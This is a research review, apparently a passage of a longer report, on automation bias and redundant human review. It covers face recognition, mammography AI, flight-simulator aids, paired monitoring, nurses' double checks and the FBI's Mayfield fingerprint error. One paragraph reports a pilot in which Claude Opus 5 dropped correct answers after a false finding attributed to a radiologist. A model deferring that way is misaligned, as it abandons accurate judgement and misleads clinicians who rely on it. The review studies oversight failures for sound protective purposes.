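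Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when people see an explicit answer. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. A control group saw only the faces. The other booklets labelled each pair "same person" or "different people". One group of volunteers believed that the labels came from a computer, and another believed that they came from a human reviewer. Each pair had one label in half of these booklets and the opposite label in the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

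The table shows how often volunteers said "same person", leaving out 33 people who failed a check with celebrity faces.

| Label | Pairs that matched | Pairs that did not match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels had about the same effect as if volunteers had copied them 6% of the time on matching pairs and 8% of the time on non-matching pairs. These rates are close to the 7% for fingerprint examiners who saw a colleague's verdict of "unsuitable".

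Howard and colleagues found clear evidence that a label changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same person". They found no clear evidence that it distracted people from the faces and made them worse at telling matches from non-matches. A reviewer can therefore study a flag as carefully as ever and still confirm more false ones, because the flag has lowered the amount of resemblance they require.

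Labels from a computer and from a person had almost equal effects. On non-matching pairs, the gap between the two labels was 8.7 percentage points when volunteers believed a computer had supplied them and 8.3 points when they believed a person had. Yet 18% of those asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a face, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Hiding a colleague's conclusion but leaving the machine's on the screen may therefore remove only one of two similar influences.

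### Scores and case details

Face recognition software often supplies a similarity score with each candidate, and sometimes personal details too. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of both on 149 adults in the United States, recruited online. In each of two simulated searches, participants compared a real surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates, rated the similarity of each face, and either identified one as the culprit or chose "none of them". The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had picked from public photographs, so every identification was presumably wrong.

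In one search, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and details at random.

| Information shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating (1–7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
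| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A high score led participants to rate a face as more similar but did not make them more likely to choose it. The candidate with the highest score always came first, so the order may explain part of the effect on ratings. A criminal record had a smaller effect on ratings, but participants chose the candidate who had one about twice as often as either of the others.

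Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number. They also note that the faces with scores were White and the faces with personal details were Black, while most participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to match, and harder judgements are more open to bias, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on an attention check, which may explain why being in prison, an apparently perfect alibi, did nothing to protect a candidate.

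Of all the participants, including those who chose nobody, 29% picked the man with the record. If two people like these saw the same record without conferring, both would pick him about 8% of the time. If the record had no effect, the figure would be under 4%. Detroit's examiners search a database that includes mug shots, so a candidate's photograph alone may suggest a criminal past to everyone who sees it.

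The participants were not professionals, and trained examiners tend to be more cautious. However, only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, according to a US government report that Stewart and Kukucka cite.

### People who do worse than the system that helps them

A reviewer can become more accurate with a system's help and still do worse than the system would by itself. Psychologists tested this with 160 people, who judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with a simulated system's answer on the screen. The participants knew the system was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, but they would have done better by accepting every answer. In earlier experiments, 101 people also improved with a system's help, from 75.8% to 85.0%, but were still less accurate than the system, which was right 97.6% of the time.

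In the larger experiment, the system made two errors in 40 pairs. The average participant corrected 1.1 of them but also overturned about 2.6 of the 38 right answers, so participants who disagreed with the system were right only about 30% of the time. Letting one reviewer overrule such a system would reduce accuracy, but an organisation could still use the disagreements to choose which cases to review again.

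Seeing the system's wrong answers also made people worse at spotting its errors. On pairs the system got wrong, participants who said they trusted it were right 78% of the time when they worked alone, but only 53% of the time when they saw its answer. If two such people worked separately and their errors were otherwise independent, both would miss a given system error 22% of the time, compared with 5% if neither had seen the answer. Accuracy fell less among participants who did not trust the system, from 78% to 67%, but they gained less from its correct answers.

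Fifteen of the 160 people successfully combined their own judgement with the system's and made no errors. They had been somewhat more accurate than average when working alone, so choosing reviewers for their skill may improve the results.

When a task is harder, people have more trouble knowing when to resist a machine's suggestion. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) recruited 320 people, who answered first, then saw a machine's suggestion and could change their answers. The table shows the results for four groups of 20 people each. The machine was right either 95% or 5% of the time.

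| Pairs and machine | Accuracy before suggestion | Accuracy after suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Easier pairs, accurate machine | 71% | 80% |
| Easier pairs, inaccurate machine | 64% | 61% |
| Harder pairs, accurate machine | 58% | 65% |
| Harder pairs, inaccurate machine | 54% | 38% |

A machine that is wrong 95% of the time makes the effect of wrong answers easy to see, though nobody would knowingly use one. People mostly ignored it on easier pairs but gave up many correct answers on harder ones, and afterwards they rated accurate and inaccurate machines as about equally useful. Answering first left a record of what people thought before they saw the machine's suggestion, but it did not stop them from following it. An organisation loses that record if reviewers see the machine's answer from the start.

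### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The largest effects come from radiology. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

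| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones but never had the radiologists rate the images without help, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. It therefore can't show how many of the wrong ratings the suggestions caused. Some radiologists would have chosen the wrong category anyway, and correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. The test was also severe, because the system was wrong in 30% of cases.

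Other experiments compare the same reviewers' judgments with and without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without help and, six weeks later, judged them again with a commercial AI system. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

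In another 14 cases the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram as suspicious. Automation bias should have made readers recall more of these women, but the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Greater reluctance to recall anyone in the second round would explain both changes, and the experiment cannot rule this out because every reader used the AI second. The eye tracker did record slightly fewer fixations per second when readers had AI and looked at cancers it had missed, which suggests that the AI also affected how they searched.

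As expected, false alarms misled less experienced readers in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans with and without AI findings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern suggests that experience protects against false flags better than the mammogram ratings imply.

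A machine's opinion can mislead even skilled people. In an older study of computer prompts in mammography, which Roy and colleagues summarise, Povyakalo and colleagues found that the prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Those six had the most sensitivity to lose because they found many cancers that the software did not mark.

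General training about AI may not do much to protect people from its errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of AI training.

### Why AI support can still find more cancers

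A Swedish trial seems to contradict these experiments. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to standard double reading without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

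The experiments on wrong suggestions and the trial measured different things. Dratsch and Taib put many AI errors in their tests to find out what happens when the AI is wrong. The trial measured the average over all cases, most of which the AI gets right. Suppose an AI system misses one cancer in five, and seeing its output lowers radiologists' sensitivity for those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the British test. That reduces overall sensitivity by 6.4 points. If the same output raises their sensitivity for the other four fifths by 10 points, that adds 8 points overall. Screening then finds more cancers in total, a net gain of 1.6 points, even though radiologists find fewer of the cancers the AI misses.

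In a laboratory test reported in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were better at telling the women with cancer from those without when they had AI support.

The Swedish trial also changed how many radiologists read each examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This assigned second readers to the women most likely to have cancer. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and the trial cannot separate the effect of these marks from the benefit of assigning second readers this way. Its overall results also don't show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a cancer. A cancer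 with a low score had only one reader, who had AI support, whereas two readers would have examined it in the control group.

A screening programme can use AI without showing radiologists its opinion first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading.

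### Cases that are hard for people and machines alike

A reviewer who repeats the AI's error may have followed the AI or found the case difficult for the same reasons. Researchers can tell these apart only if people and machines judge the same cases separately. They can do this with old mammograms by running AI on images that radiologists read years earlier without it.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 breast cancers from the Norwegian programme. The AI gave its highest score, 10, to 92.7% of the 949 cancers found at screening but to only 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers, which the programme had missed. The AI and the programme could not have influenced each other, but their misses have a correlation of about 0.56 if a score below 10 counts as a miss.

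This figure overstates how much the AI and the radiologists share blind spots, because no reader could have found some of the interval cancers. The researchers also chose a sample with an unusually high number of cancers, and the mix of cancers may differ from that in ordinary screening. Still, the AI gave its top score to 122 cancers that the programme had missed, which helps explain how AI support can raise sensitivity even when the AI and the radiologists share many errors.

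A more accurate AI system may still miss the same cancers as its users. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of one system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The system improved on the cancers that radiologists already found, but not on those they missed.

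False alarms can overlap too. The British readers, working without AI and so not influenced by it, wrongly recalled 79% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. Two thirds of the women in that test had cancer, which may have made the readers quicker to recall. In such cases, two people could easily confirm a false flag because the image looked suspicious.

How much human and machine errors overlap varies from task to task. In the face-matching experiment with 160 people, participants working alone correctly judged about 78% of the pairs the system got wrong, slightly below their 82% average for all pairs. People could therefore have caught most of these errors if they had not seen the system's answer. However, the researchers had added some of the system's errors, choosing pairs on which the real algorithm was least certain, so a real system's errors might be harder to catch.

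Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which Zöller and colleagues compared diagnoses by physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. The models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled the physicians' errors. That is a reason to pair a person with a model instead of using two models, but it does not make the person and the model independent. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of how often unaided clinicians and a language model are both wrong on a hospital's own cases.

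### Two reviewers who see the same output

A simple calculation gives the error correlation that a shared output creates between two reviewers who never confer. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share q of cases. A reviewer errs with probability a when the AI is right and b when it is wrong, so the average error rate is e = (1 − q)a + qb. If two reviewers are equally good and have nothing else in common, their error correlation is

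q(1 − q)(b − a)² / (e(1 − e))

Applied to the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where the AI was wrong in 30% of cases, this calculation gives a correlation of 0.32 for inexperienced radiologists and 0.14 for very experienced ones. Some mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read, in which case the calculation attributes some of the effect of difficulty to the AI.

A more accurate AI reduces the overall correlation but does not remove the problem in the cases it gets wrong. If it were wrong only 5% of the time and inexperienced readers responded in the same way, the correlation would fall to about 0.10. But both readers would still err on 64% (0.802²) of the cases the AI got wrong, and these are the errors a second reader is meant to catch.

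When reviewers see only cases the AI has flagged, its influence can raise both reviewers' error rates without making their errors more correlated among the false flags. In the aneurysm experiment, inexperienced readers saw something suspicious in 37% of the scans with false AI findings when they worked without AI, and in 77% when they saw the findings. Two independent readers would both see something suspicious in 13% of these scans without AI and 59% with it. An audit that measured only the correlation between the two readers would miss this change. If flags also carry scores, a misleadingly high score can fool both reviewers about the same flag, as a close lookalike can, making their errors more correlated as well as more frequent.

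Few experiments have tested two or more people on the same AI output. The experiments described so far measured individual answers. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists read the high-scoring mammograms, but the main results compare whole screening arrangements. The closest test is *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Three radiologists shared the double reading of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The second reader did not know the first reader's answer, and if either flagged a case, two of the three radiologists discussed it. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the output of a commercial AI system in view.

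| Result after discussion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, out of 379 | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 379 | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. Blind second reading did not prevent this. The losses came before the discussions, when both readers passed women whom at least one of them had flagged without AI. The discussions did not account for the difference, since 11 flagged cancers were dismissed at that stage both with and without AI. After seeing the AI's output, the first readers withdrew 66 flags, 25 of them on women with cancer. The second reader withdrew 102, including 32 on women with cancer. Between them, they added six flags.

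The AI also spared 71 healthy women a needless recall. On its own it flagged 69% of the cancers and correctly passed 96% of the healthy women, and the radiologists moved towards its stricter standard. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not test pairs in which only one reader saw the AI's result, so the experiment cannot show how many of the lost cancers a colleague who had not seen it would have caught.

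A second AI system used in place of a person may not give an independent opinion, because earlier opinions can also influence a model's output. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a clinician and a language model each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first and in 48% when it answered second.

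The source of the earlier opinion may matter more to models than it did to the volunteers who judged faces. In a pilot with 20 medical images, Roy and colleagues let AI models answer a question and then gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a radiologist's statement, but in only one of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The two findings also had different formats, so the radiologist's authority may not fully explain the result.

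## Experiments and observations on people who share a checking task

Reviewers may check less carefully because they know somebody else is checking the same thing, even if they never learn what that person concluded. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

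Loafing does harm even when reviewers' errors are independent. In the worked example with 9,500 false flags and 500 true ones, suppose two reviewers, each counting on the other, confirm a quarter of the flags without examining them and judge the rest as before. Each now confirms 32.5% of the false flags (the 25% they skip plus 10% of the other 75%). If they skip flags at random, their errors remain independent, but both reviewers confirm about 1,003 false flags, compared with 950 for one reviewer who examines everything. They also both confirm only about 428 true flags, compared with 450 for the single reviewer.

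### Crews and solo operators in a flight simulation

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues studied students operating a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, and which button to press. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any announcement by looking elsewhere on the screen.

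In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

The second experiment tested whether another person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot also watched for events while working through multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio work. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again left out six events and gave six wrong instructions.

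Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size made no significant difference to either figure. If each member of a pair had been as watchful as a person working alone, and their errors had been independent, a pair would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a benefit that large, though it could have failed to detect a small one.

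The experiment does not show why the second person added so little. Co-pilots may have made less effort, or the multiplication may have kept them too busy. They may also have noticed a problem but failed to persuade the pilot, the only one who could press the buttons. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that crews of real pilots made these errors too, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

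Skitka also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another learned that they had to, and a third learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for the group told they had to verify and 3.84 for the group told only that they could. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

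None of the training reduced the number of events that participants missed when the aid failed to announce them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported this result in the journal version of the study. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid misses an event, they have no cue and can catch it only by watching the gauges as if they had no aid.

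### Partners who check less

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured checking directly by recording when people opened the data behind a machine's conclusion. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had 46 people run a simulated chemical plant partly controlled by an automated system. People who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the automated system checked it less often than people working alone and were more likely to miss its failures.

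Two people who each check less may still catch more between them than one careful person. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people, nearly all students, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). In each of 144 trials, an automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber, and participants could verify the report by opening two readings. They also had two other tasks to do at the same time. Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who would monitor the same process at the next workstation, behind a partition, and were told that only the team's performance would count.

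People working alone fully checked an average of 112 trials, and people with a partner checked 85. Pairs covered 125 trials if a check by either partner counts. This was not significantly more than one person checked alone, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person.

Their averages suggest a smaller loss. If partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 trials. They actually covered 125, about halfway between that and the 112 covered by one person alone, so the pairs may have lost about half of what the second person could have added to loafing. With so few participants, the experiment could not distinguish a modest gain from none. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

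The pairs' advantage was largest at the start. They covered more trials than people working alone in the first two of the twelve blocks, but then solo participants began to check more often while those with partners checked slightly less. The session lasted only 48 minutes. If the trend continued through a working day, a pilot of a new review arrangement could overstate its long-term benefit.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reported two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together performed no better than one person.

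Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how well people do alone. If someone alone finds 60% of failures, each person finds 45% with a partner, and the pair together finds 70%, assuming their misses are independent. If someone alone finds 89%, each finds about 67% with a partner, and the pair still finds only 89%. Careful reviewers therefore have more to lose from this arrangement than mediocre ones, because they leave fewer errors for a second person to catch.

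### Feedback on each person's work

Both Manzey and Cymek also tested a remedy by telling some participants with partners to expect feedback on their individual performance. In the 2013 experiment, this made people check more often and reduced the loafing effect. In the 2018 experiments, people who expected feedback checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, and pairs did better than individuals.

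The tasks and the partner's role were the same with and without feedback, so the extra workload of the simulation cannot explain why people without feedback checked less. They seem to have tried less hard because nobody could tell what each of them had contributed. An organisation that records only a joint decision creates the same conditions. However, participants expected feedback only once, after a short session, so these experiments do not show whether the effect would last if reviewers received feedback every month and learned that it had no consequences.

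In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied a routine error-checking task. They found that a backup can make people feel more or less accountable, depending on the backup's status, and that more accountable people work more accurately and spend longer on the task.

### When a colleague has already looked

The partners in Berlin worked side by side, but most stacked reviews run in sequence. This gives both reviewers a reason to relax, because the first knows that someone else will look later and the second knows that someone has already looked. Both reasons remain even when the second reviewer is blinded.

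Cymek and Manzey studied the second checker in a 2022 experiment on quality control of chemical products, which *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises. The second checker could see how well the first was doing. When the first made almost no errors, second checkers checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole inspection alone. The second check exists to catch the first checker's errors, though it may be sensible to save effort when those errors are rare.

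Hiding the first reviewer's answers should make it harder for the second reviewer to learn that the first is reliable. But it would not help if the second already knows the first's reputation, as people in a small laboratory usually do.

The first inspector can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. To record where participants looked and for how long, the researchers blurred each image except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse.

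One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects already marked. The robot's marks were correct in the first three quarters of the session, but five of the 24 defects in the last quarter had no mark. Participants who worked with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five, compared with 4.23 for those who worked alone.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each board they uncovered or how long they searched. Both reported trying hard and feeling responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group continued to search the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an organisation cannot detect loafing by asking reviewers about their effort or by logging how long they keep a case open. It has to measure what they miss, which requires cases with known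 answers, such as test cases planted in the queue.

Loafing is only one possible explanation. People working alone had practised finding defects for three quarters of the session, while the robot had marked every defect for the others. The evidence for the difference is also fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction in about one in 15 experiments.

Even with the loss, the person and the robot together did better than a person alone. Assuming participants left the robot's 19 correct marks in place, the team found about 22 of the last 24 defects, or 93%, whereas people working alone found about 80% of defects over the session. If the person had stayed as alert as those working alone, the team would have found 97%.

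Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, looked for loafing among both first and second inspectors and found none. Participants evaluated data from inspections that look for flaws in a component without damaging it. First inspectors who believed that someone would repeat their work made as much effort as those working alone. Second inspectors who heard that the first inspector was more experienced did better, although Bertović had expected them to do worse. She suggests that some people may have worked harder to compensate for a partner, but also notes limitations in the method. Loafing is therefore a risk of sequential review, but it is not inevitable.

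Most participants in the Chicago and Berlin experiments were students doing an unfamiliar task in which failure would harm no one, so they may have loafed more than professionals would. But people in a laboratory know that researchers are watching, and Cymek and colleagues think loafing could be more pronounced in real workplaces. Some social psychologists, who have found that people often work harder in groups than alone, argue instead that a reliance on laboratory experiments has made group work look worse than it is.

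### Nurses who check the same dose

Some evidence from professionals comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. In an *independent* double check, which resembles a blind second review, each nurse verifies the drug, the dose and the other details separately. In a *primed* check, which resembles an open second review, one nurse tells the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug.

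Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks, and draws on two studies by her team. The more recent is a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses prepared medicines in two-hour simulations that contained 640 opportunities to catch a planted error. Each pair worked under both single checking and independent double checking, in random order.

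The table shows the share of planted errors that nurses detected. The last column gives the calculated share that two nurses would detect if each did as well as a nurse checking alone and their misses were independent.

| Nurses' clinical experience | Single check | Independent double check | Expected from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
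| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses gained nearly as much from a second check as the calculation predicts, and pairs of them missed fewer than half as many errors as one nurse alone. Less experienced nurses did worse in pairs, dropping from 73.0% to 67.0%. Shared blind spots cannot explain this drop, because even two people who always miss the same errors do as well together as either does alone. Either the drop was due to chance, which is possible with this number of nurses, or each nurse checked less well when paired.

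In the trial, less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The first checker has no earlier answer to follow, so this looks like loafing. An unfamiliar procedure may also have distracted them, since nurses told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward and did not reflect their normal practice.

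Westbrook writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure can only describe individual nurses, because the pairs as a whole detected more errors than single nurses did. The trial supports her objection to requiring double checks from everyone, but it also shows that independent checks can work well for experienced staff. These checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

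### What happens on the ward

The earlier study by Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. The observers recorded what happened:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
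| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The policy required an independent check by a second person. Nurses almost always involved a second person, but the check was almost never independent, so a manager who counted signatures would have wrongly concluded that compliance was excellent.

A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the child's records. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. After allowing for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers found no clear association between double-checking and errors. Their estimate is imprecise because so few doses went without a double check. It is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the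 odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth.

The study included too few independent checks to analyse, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. It also cannot separate loafing from priming, because either could make a nurse who hears the expected dose from a colleague look less carefully.

The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, but only three reported whether and how they distinguished primed from independent checks. Three of the 13 studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks.

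*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks or do them badly. It also notes that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, concluded that primed checks had emerged as a way to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures, and called them "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

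If such checks add little, hospitals should be able to drop them without harm. Westbrook cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months, among 4,417 children, errors, deaths and the length of hospital stays did not increase. This is encouraging, but other changes in the unit over that time could have hidden a small effect.

Nurses in Sydney also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require it under the policy. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for those that one nurse checked alone, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for other factors. Nearly all the optional checks were primed too, so a primed second check can still be useful. Nurses may have paid more attention because they had asked for help with a dose they were unsure about, and those with less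 than two years' experience asked more often. However, a reviewer who is wrong but has no doubts would not ask for help.

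## Cases in which several people passed on a false flag

A false flag can get past several people in three ways. They may all examine it and reach the same wrong answer, they may approve it without examining it, or one of them may object and be ignored. All three happened in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with a terrorist attack in Madrid to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

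The fullest account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The table lists the people who checked the match before Mayfield's release and what each already knew.

| Reviewer | Already knew | Examination | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner | Computer's list of 20 candidates | Full | Match |
| Verifier | First examiner's conclusion | Apparently full, but without notes | Match |
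| Unit chief | Both examiners' conclusions | Partial at first | Match |
| Two colleagues, informally | First examiner's conclusion, in at least one case | Brief | None, though both saw differences |
| Another unit chief | The finished report | Format and required contents only | Approved |
| Spanish police | The FBI's conclusion | Full, then repeated by three teams | No match |
| Court-appointed expert | The FBI's conclusion | From digital images, in about a day | Match |

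### The database search and the first examiner

The bombs went off on commuter trains on 11 March 2004 and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a van and sent the FBI images of the fingerprints on it. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked the features of one print and searched databases that covered more than 47 million people. Ouhnane Daoud, the Algerian who had left the print, was not among them. The software returned the most similar prints it found, and Mayfield's was fourth on one list of 20.

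Green knew only an FBI number and which finger the candidate print came from, so Mayfield's religion and work cannot explain the first error. The resemblance between Mayfield's print and Daoud's explains much of it. Ten of the features that Green matched to Mayfield's print later matched Daoud's too, in their positions and in the number of ridges between them. The search had selected Mayfield's print for its resemblance, which made this a hard case of the kind that leads separate reviewers to make the same error.

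Within a week Green had charted 15 points as matching Mayfield's print, but five of them correspond to nothing on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that Green had worked backwards from Mayfield's clear print and read its features into the blurred mark. The upper left part of the mark did not fit Mayfield's print at all. Green attributed this to a second touch, perhaps by another finger or another person.

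Before he finished the comparison, Green asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two prints on the screen. Wieners said it looked good. So even the first examiner had a colleague's encouragement before he reached a conclusion, and Wieners was later one of the people who confirmed it.

### The colleagues who confirmed the match

Wieners chose John Massey as the verifier. Massey had retired from the FBI after 35 years as a fingerprint examiner and worked for the unit on contract. He knew Green had declared a match, but he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion. The Inspector General found no sign that he had simply approved his colleague's work. But Massey kept no record of his reasoning and declined an interview, so nobody can tell whether he would have found the match if he had not expected one.

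Wieners is easier to assess because he explained himself. The upper left of the mark had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation without fully examining the mark himself. He later said that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. This looks more like the deference in an information cascade than a failure to see the discrepancy.

FBI policy did not require Wieners to verify anything. Yet when the FBI asked a court for a warrant, it stated that both Wieners and Massey had verified a "100% identification". A judge reading this would have counted three examiners, but the original identification had involved at most two full examinations, and the second examiner knew the first's conclusion.

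Another unit chief then carried out what the laboratory called a peer review, checking the report's format and whether it included the required information. The review did not cover whether the prints matched, so this approval added no evidence that they did.

The unit's history is another reason to doubt that its verifications were independent. Examiners had to refer any disagreement with a verifier to a supervisor or unit chief. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001, and his unit had completed thousands of identifications, but he had never had to settle such a dispute. If verifiers had declined one identification in 1,000, the chance of no disputes in 3,000 would be about 5%. By comparison, examiners in the seven-month retest failed to repeat about one in ten of their own earlier identifications and exclusions.

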